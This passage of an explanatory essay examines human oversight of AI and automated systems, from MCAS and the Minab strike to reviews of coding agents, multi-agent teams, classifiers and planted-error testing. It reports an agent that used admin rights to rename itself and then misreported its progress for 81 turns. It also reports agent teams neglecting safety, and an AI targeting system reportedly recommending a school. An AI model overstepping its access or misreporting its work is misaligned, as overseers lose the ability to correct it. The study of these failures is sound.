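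Boeing told the House committee that its experts had considered repeated activation and expected crews to manage it with well-understood techniques. The best evidence for this view is the Lion Air crew who landed safely, but they managed it only after several activations and some trial and error, not immediately. A safeguard that works for one crew in three is far too weak for an airliner. The committee also cites a review by several aviation authorities that found no studies supporting the pilot reaction times assumed in FAA guidance.

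The organisation also had chances to correct the design. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down. Participants in a meeting that month concluded that a redesign was unnecessary. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 recorded that a pilot reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. The programme's chief engineer said that he learned of the finding only while preparing for his 2020 interview with the committee.

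Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, because engineers on a new aircraft raise many concerns and investigators go back to the ones that proved right. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, were also highly critical of Boeing. But the documents include a test result as well as an opinion, and the NTSB separately concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots. An organisation preoccupied with failure would have treated one slow pilot out of two as a reason for more tests. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who count on an immediate response from pilots consider every alert that could accompany the failure.

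### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

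In an inquiry that began in March, the Pentagon interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also relays a CNN report that the military delayed a separate review of the intelligence. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings in July. The Pentagon had still not published them on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

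Accounts of the cause therefore rest largely on what officials have told reporters. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's review, blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their account, but its headline goes further than they did. They named AI as one of several causes, and the Pentagon has made no such finding public. The AI was Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. EconoTimes relays Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

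Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

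These statements may all be true. Software that receives an old record of a military site can process it as designed and still recommend a school as a target. Palantir could then be right about its software even though the combined system of data, software, analysts and commanders failed. Even if a person made the final decision, that would not show that they could have recognised the error. Petraeus said who he believed had decided, and Amodei's remark about human decisions describes how the system is meant to work.

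What the decision-maker could have known depends on what they were shown. If they saw old images with the date displayed, they had a reason to ask for newer ones, but may have lacked the attention or time to do so. If they saw only a recommendation and a confident label, they lacked epistemic access, however careful they were. Checking the recommendation against the database it came from would not have helped, because both would contain the same mistake. Only an independent source, such as a recent image or a person who knew the town, could have exposed the mistake.

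Some of that knowledge may have existed elsewhere in the military. Newsweek refers to press reports that warnings were ignored. If those reports are right, the military had information that either did not reach the person who approved the strike or did not change the decision. Staffing cuts would make such a failure more likely by leaving fewer people to look for newer evidence and pass it on.

The pace of the campaign may also have mattered. Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the school, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. Early preparation would have allowed more time for checking, but also more time for the intelligence to go out of date, so targets properly checked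 months earlier would have needed checking again on the day of the strike.

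## Human review of AI agents

A radiologist reading a marked scan judges one AI output at a time, whereas an AI agent produces a long series of actions. An agent is a model, usually a language model, combined with software that lets it use tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. The person who set the task may see only the finished product. This makes the third and fourth premises less likely to hold, namely that a person who checks a machine still judges independently and has the knowledge, time and power to correct an error.

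### Errors that spread and actions that nobody can undo

If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Agents correct some of their own mistakes, so they may succeed at more than 37 percent of such tasks. But an uncorrected mistake can affect every later step.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a test in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had administrator rights in the company's chat program. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who checked near the end would have seen an agent waiting for a message, which seems harmless.

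Wang and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the larger of their two collections, the first error typically came 18 percent of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 72 percent of all the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of these runs no agent acted on it. A person reading the record might have caught many of the errors. However, the study covered only failed runs, so it does not show how often the records of successful runs contain equally worrying evidence. The researchers also used an AI model to do the classification and had not yet had people check a sample of it.

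According to the same analysis, returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated it. A restart also cannot take back an email or a payment, so a person has to review such actions before the agent takes them, but can check a draft document afterwards.

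### How much time a reviewer has

Approval before every action is slow, and the reviewer's time runs out quickly. If a reviewer does nothing else:

Seconds per approval = 3,600 ÷ (agents × actions per hour × share sent for approval)

Suppose each agent takes 600 actions an hour.

| Agents | Share sent for approval | Approvals per hour | Seconds for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 600 | 6 |
| 1 | 20% | 120 | 30 |
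| 4 | 20% | 480 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2% | 48 | 75 |

The reviewer has more than a minute to understand an action only in the last row, where 98 percent of actions go ahead without approval. An agent can also wait for its reviewer, which allows more time for review but loses much of the agent's speed.

Many organisations have dealt with this by limiting what agents can do on their own. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the developers of 86 agent systems that organisations were using or piloting. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68 percent said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In interviews with 20 teams, developers said they had chosen such limits deliberately. Some also restricted the actions an agent could take, for example by letting it write bug reports for engineers but not change the running system.

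The survey relied on developers' own accounts, recruited them largely through the researchers' professional networks, and ended in October 2025. Agents have since taken on longer tasks. According to the website jc-aiwiki's summary of an Anthropic study, the longest stretches of work by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so most reviewers still had short pieces of work to check.

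### Checking without finding the defect

More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look for the right thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks of the kind a gym's booking system might need. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed those checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

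They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts.

| Task | Hidden defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
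| Order a waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate labels | Left duplicates that differed only in capital letters | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |
| All tasks | | 28 of 71 (39%) | 4.13 |

Detection rates varied ninefold between tasks, but reviewers' average confidence hardly changed. Of the 43 failed attempts with a confidence rating, 34 had a rating of 4 or 5. The reviewers' confidence was therefore almost useless for telling which programs worked.

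In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants went beyond the supplied checks, such as by running an example or asking the agent to look over its code. But in 23 attempts, these efforts were too general to target any particular risk. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

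Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 attempts. They failed to recognise it in 5 of those, and recognised it but did not fix it in another 4. They had the power to correct the code and could work until they were satisfied with it, but they usually lacked epistemic access, because they did not know which test would expose the mistake. Programming skill helped, with beginners fixing 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, although those groups had only six and seven people respectively.

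Feedback may help too. After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, so the improvement came from better checks. Practice may account for some of the improvement. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence of how long vigilance lasts.

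The programs were small and had planted defects, and some participants said they would have checked important work more carefully. But real projects contain far more code, and nobody tells reviewers that the supplied checks are incomplete.

### Finding an error in an agent's record

Agents usually leave a record of their steps, which could give reviewers the access they lack. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people use such records. Their agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first of three studies, twelve employees of a technology company used it for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed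 to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared ways to summarise the record. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty. Participants' explanations are more informative. Many said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include a price that the agent made up.

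For the last study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and tested it on twelve new people. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77 percent compared with 73, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small study. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. The new display was built from the agent's own record, so it didn't make checking more independent. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the record described as met, even if the record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

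### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these problems get worse with use. A person working with an agent has to supervise it while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. Repeated requests for approval tire the person, who starts to approve by habit. The person also loses practice at the work itself, which Bainbridge warned would happen to plant operators.

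The paper adds that developers could make this worse without intending to. Companies use approvals and other signs of user satisfaction to train and evaluate models. If tired people approve whatever has a confident, readable summary, training on those approvals will favour confident summaries over correct work. Mistakes will then be harder for the next reviewers to spot. This loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and does not measure it.

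Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build pauses into agents. A reviewer might have to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Developers could also define which actions an agent may take alone and group related changes so that the reviewer judges a complete piece of work. Employers would provide breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, and would stop rewarding people for the volume they approve. They could also watch for warning signs, such as reviews that stay short as the agent's work becomes more complex. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to rate staff.

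Most of these proposals come from research on other kinds of automation and have not yet been tested with people who review agents' work. Recording a judgement first did not fully protect the physicians in Chanda's experiment. Presenting changes together reduces the number of decisions but gives the reviewer more to understand at once.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing hidden defects. This suggests that use alone does not teach people to check, but it does not support the claim that use erodes the ability. The evidence for fatigue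 within a session is stronger than that for a lasting loss of skill.

### The case for selective review

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop paying close attention to these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of them, but that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention because most of the commands are probably safe.

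A test with planted commands is more informative. The programmer Simon Willison describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and, partway through the session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. According to a summary by Hyrax, a software website, the testers blocked the command 13.6 percent of the time. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, an AI model that screens each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

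Anthropic sells the product, and paid testers may care less about a dangerous command than people whose own files are at risk. A buyer would also need to know how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. Still, the gap is so large that these concerns are unlikely to reverse the result for obviously dangerous commands.

Under selective review, a person sees only the actions that a rule or classifier picks out. The share of dangerous actions they stop is the share sent to them multiplied by the share of those they recognise. Suppose a reviewer who sees everything recognises 15 percent of dangerous actions. If a rule sends only 70 percent of them, but the lighter load lets the reviewer recognise half of those, the reviewer stops 35 percent, despite never seeing the other 30 percent. If recognition rose only to 20 percent, the reviewer would stop 14 percent, slightly less than when reviewing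 everything. The case for selective review therefore depends on how much a lighter load improves recognition.

People seem to check an agent's plans more carefully than its permission requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission requests. A rejection does not always mean that the user found a mistake, since some users may have changed their minds about what they wanted. But a plan is a natural place for a person to contribute. In about 400,000 sessions that Anthropic analysed for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people typically made most decisions about what to do, while the agent made most decisions about how to do it.

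As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. According to jc-aiwiki, about 20 percent of new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals, compared with more than 40 percent of the most experienced. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent. This could mean that they supervise more skilfully or give the agent harder tasks.

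Reviewing only an agent's plans would miss many failures that occur when it carries them out. For example, a reviewer who approves a plan to delete old files has not checked which files the agent will treat as old. Wang and colleagues traced 24 of the 95 failures they studied to planning and 34 to executing a step.

### AI reviewers as an added layer

A second AI can examine every action without tiring, so it is well suited to fill that gap. In Anthropic's test, the human testers missed 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the classifier missed 116. If their misses were independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the commands the classifier missed, so the two together would have missed about 100. That is far fewer than the testers missed alone, but only slightly fewer than the classifier did. The 16 extra catches could still matter if each of those commands would have destroyed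 a database.

The calculation covers only commands that are dangerous in themselves. A safe command can still do something the user did not want, and the user is often best placed to notice. Many pairs of models also make the same mistakes, so an AI reviewer may share the agent's. The reviewer is more useful if it uses different evidence, for example by checking a claimed price against the website instead of reading the agent's explanation.

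In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, every team that used an AI to judge an agent's work also used human review. Some teams sent experts the outputs on which the judge had low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal mistakes that the judge confidently accepts. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that an independent judge could have reached 74 percent of the failures they studied, compared with 33 percent for human review. These figures are estimates from reading the records, and nobody reran the tasks with a judge in place.

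It is uncertain whether AI and human reviewers can keep up as agents improve. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, introduces a report on how well today's oversight would work on more capable AI and what could weaken it. The report is based partly on 25 expert interviews.

### Teams of agents that check less

Putting more agents on a task does not necessarily add more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.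 No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, which involved a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's general ability or its results on the other task.

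Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Scott Sagan had warned of a similar problem among guards at nuclear sites. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete sepsis program, and to fix a harm they discovered. Across the five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage on that task, which shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This fits their explanation, but the AI that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each program's score, which could have influenced its labels. The link between these behaviours and the gap was also weaker in the news task.

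Having agents review one another's work did not reliably make teams as safe as single agents, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Group chats helped in some cases. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole program and to make one programmer the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. With both, teams performed about as safely as single agents on the sepsis task, and nearly as safely on the news task with every model but one. The document alone did not lead to more testing, and seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious.

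Unlike an ordinary reviewer of one module, a safety lead sees the whole program and has the power to correct it. Sterz and colleagues ask for much the same in a human overseer. But the researchers who tested safety leads used only Claude models, with no people on the teams. A person in that role would have to understand the combined work of eight programmers, which would take far more time than approving a single action.

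## How to show that the combined system is reliable

The fifth premise in the case for combined systems is that people can measure the reliability of the combination and maintain it. Separate test scores for the AI and the people, even when put together, do not determine how often the combination fails.

### What to measure

Suppose two hospitals use the same AI, which gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Each hospital's doctors get 200 of the same 1,000 cases wrong when they work without the AI.

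| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that doctors correct (of 100) | 70 | 20 |
| Correct AI outputs that doctors wrongly override (of 900) | 9 | 45 |
| Wrong final decisions (of 1,000) | 39 | 125 |

The separate scores are identical, but Hospital B makes more than three times as many wrong decisions as Hospital A, and more than the AI would make alone. The difference comes from how people act when the AI is right and when it is wrong, the two conditions in the reliability formula for breast screening. Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent. Such a comparison measures the combined system but does not show whether doctors should focus on catching more of the AI's errors or on overriding fewer of its correct answers.

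An organisation therefore needs at least four measurements of people working with the AI:

- the share of the AI's wrong outputs that people correct
- the share of its correct outputs that people wrongly override
- the share of its correct outputs that people question, including those they later accept (false alarms)
- the time people take to intervene, compared with the time available before harm occurs

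Noticing an error does not count as correcting it. In 31 percent of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error. An average intervention time can also mislead. If harm follows after eight seconds, an average of six seconds can still include interventions that take nine and come too late.

The most important measurement depends on people's role in the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when an AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy with it. Time matters most for taking over. For synergy, overriding the AI when it is right matters as much as missing its errors, because each wrong override removes some of the AI's benefit.

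### Separating skill from suspicion

A reviewer who objects to every output will catch every error, even if they can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the ability to tell them apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting (the criterion). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using the theory to study how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

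*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The reviewer objects to a share H of wrong outputs and a share F of correct ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.6. A higher c means the reviewer objects less readily.

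The table compares three invented reviewers who each check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. In this example, objecting to a wrong output corrects it, and objecting to a correct one makes it wrong.

| | Hesitant | Suspicious | Discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to wrong outputs | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Objects to correct outputs | 5% | 21% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
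| AI errors left in place | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct outputs made wrong | 45 | 189 | 45 |
| Total wrong | 95 | 209 | 65 |

The suspicious reviewer catches 30 more errors than the hesitant one but is no better at telling errors from correct outputs. Which reviewer is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If leaving an AI error in place does 10 units of harm and spoiling a correct output does 1, the hesitant reviewer's mistakes do 545 units of harm and the suspicious reviewer's do 389.

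An employer can change a reviewer's criterion with instructions or incentives, but raising sensitivity takes better information, more time or more skill. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check recommendations, notes that a single accuracy score cannot show whether criterion or sensitivity has changed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of studies of people using AI, because two designs can produce equal accuracy while shifting people's criterion by different amounts.

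The best criterion depends on how often the AI is wrong. A reviewer should object when the evidence is more typical of a wrong output than of a right one by at least this ratio:

Threshold = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a wrong objection ÷ cost of a missed error)

If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong objection, the best threshold is 0.9 when the AI errs in 10 percent of cases and 9.9 when it errs in 1 percent. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.6 who always used the best threshold would catch about 81 percent of the first AI's errors and 28 percent of the second's. A reviewer's catch rate can therefore fall as a sensible response to a better AI, without any loss of skill or attention. A catch rate measured with one AI also may not hold for another.

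### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a combined system handles n independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system handles n test cases without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For example, 300 cases without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 1 percent. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs during the test.

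A system also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If the target is one failure in 10,000 cases, a system that just meets it has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure, while one that fails once in 100,000 cases has a 74 percent chance.

Measuring the people separately does not shorten the test if they see only errors the AI makes naturally. Suppose the AI errs in 1 percent of cases and the hospital wants to show that people miss no more than 1 percent of those errors, so that at most one case in 10,000 gets past both. The hospital would have to watch them catch 300 errors in a row, which would take about 30,000 cases. Somebody would also need to know the right answer in every case to be sure that no error had gone unnoticed.

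The bound holds only if the test cases resemble future ones and are independent. If one careful radiologist reviews all 300 errors, the result is good evidence about that radiologist but weak evidence about the rest of the department.

### Planting errors to test the people who check

An organisation can get the 300 errors faster by planting them among real cases. Many airports test baggage screeners this way. The X-ray system projects a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it had projected one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the false image.

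In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined almost 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more false threats also did better in the covert tests. A false-threat score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test.

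But screeners found 79 percent of the real items and a larger share of the false threats. Scores on planted errors can therefore help to identify weaker screeners, but they do not give the true miss rate. Even comparing screeners takes many images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per person were enough for a first indication, but that decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, required more than 200 on average.

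Part of the gap between false and real threats may come from unrealistic images, since screeners might learn to spot the flaws in them instead of the weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, they found that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65 percent of the images with threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent of those with threats projected onto bags.

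Planting errors also makes them more common. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9 percent of bags contained a false threat, far more than would contain a real bomb. People find a larger share of the things they see often, so planting may keep screeners alert, but their catch rate may fall if the planting stops. In the signal detection example, a reviewer who normally catches 28 percent of wrong outputs could catch 81 percent during a test that raised the share of wrong outputs from 1 to 10 percent. Screeners may also assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that the bag contains no false threat.

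Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They also had no usable record of false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score.

The same method can test people who review AI output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians reviewing the messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

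The result of a test with planted errors depends on which errors are planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, made by deleting information, so a test without omissions would have made the systems look better. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. An organisation can reduce this problem by planting mistakes its own AI has made, although these won't include mistakes that nobody has found.

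### How much review a target requires

Planted errors test how well people check the outputs they see, but an organisation also has to decide which outputs to show them. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, published a method for this in September. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. The organisation first sets the reliability it needs, then finds the cheapest way of using human review to reach it. In the simplest arrangement, the AI states its confidence in each answer, and a person reviews the answers below some threshold:

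Reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of review

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half the cases to choose each system's threshold, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on its reliability with review was at least 76 percent.

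The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The third row is calculated from the published figures.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half of cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of answers sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower confidence bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |
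| Lowest review success rate at which it still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted which of its answers were right, so its threshold left fewer mistakes among the accepted answers.

The test also shows the value of a confidence bound. A third system, GLM-5.2, sent only 10.9 percent of its answers for review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2 percent, just above the target. The lower bound on that estimate was 72.5 percent, below the target, so the system did not qualify.

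The human contribution is the weakest part of the result, because no one reviewed the answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would succeed 90 percent of the time. In practice, reviewers would get the answers the AI was least sure about, which may be the hardest cases, and they might see its wrong answer first. The last row of the table shows that if reviewers succeeded only 70 percent of the time, Sonnet 5 would still qualify and GPT-5.4 would not. An employer would need to measure its reviewers' success rate on the cases they would receive.

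The difference in the amount of review is also less precise than it looks. Chatrath and colleagues set thresholds to exceed the target by five points, and some systems produced only a few different confidence levels, so a threshold could send many more cases for review than necessary. The researchers call the amount of review at a single target a noisy summary and prefer to compare systems across a range of targets. A standard of 76 percent is low for medical work, and a test of this size could not show that a system met a very high one. Even 375 cases without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 0.8 percent.

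A trial of the combined system, such as MASAI in breast screening, does not need to assume how well people review. But it costs far more and cannot compare dozens of possible thresholds.

### Safety cases and shared authority in aviation

A test result becomes useful when someone can explain why it should hold in the intended use. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. For example, a hospital might claim that its radiologists and software together will miss no more than 2 percent of brain bleeds. It would divide this into smaller claims, such as one that the software misses no more than 10 percent of bleeds and another that radiologists catch at least 80 percent of the ones the software misses. The hospital would need evidence for each claim and would state its assumptions, such as how long radiologists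 have for each scan.

Setting out the argument makes it easier to challenge. A reviewer should ask for tests of claims such as Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to an MCAS fault. But a well-organised argument can still contain a false assumption, particularly if the people who wrote it want the system approved, so someone independent needs to examine it.

Aviation safety assessments traditionally calculate failure probabilities for hardware. For software, they rely instead on disciplined development and on system designs that limit the effect of mistakes. A learned model does not fit this approach well, because its behaviour is statistical. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to account for this uncertainty and to show that a system with AI carries no more risk than an equivalent traditional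 one.

The concept paper classifies AI systems by how they share authority with the person using them. Authority means being able to make a decision without the other's approval.

| Level | What the AI does | Person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Organising incoming information for a pilot |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
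| 2A | Acts automatically, while the person can check every decision and override every action | Full | Automatic landing that the pilot can abort |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the person | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Acts by itself, while the person can override it when safety requires, after an alert | Limited | A fleet of drones with one operator |
| 3B | Acts with nobody supervising | None | – |

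The 2024 guidance covered only the first four rows. In June 2026, EASA proposed extending it to advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent.

The levels help testers decide what to test. At level 1B, the main concern is whether people recognise bad suggestions. At level 3A, it is whether the alert comes and the operator responds in time. But the levels describe formal authority, and a pilot with "full" authority at level 2A may still stop paying attention. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that placing a human in the loop is not enough and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

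The same paper suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. Checking only a sample is not full verification, and a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may not be independent.

### What to test again after a change

The 2024 concept paper quotes European air traffic rules that define a functional system as a combination of "procedures, human resources and equipment". By that definition, replacing half the staff is a change to the system, just as replacing the software is. EASA therefore wants a safety assessment before the system enters service and a continuing assessment based on operational data afterwards.

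Some changes don't require a complete new test. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish between changes that require only a new calculation, those that require rescoring stored results, and those that require running the AI again. The table also applies this idea to the people.

| Change | What the organisation can reuse | What it must measure again |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter reliability target | All measurements | Nothing, but it must recalculate and may need more cases |
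| A different mix of familiar cases | Failure rates for each kind of case | The new mix, and a sample of people's decisions |
| A new kind of case, such as scans from a new machine | Results for the old kinds | The AI's errors and people's responses on the new kind |
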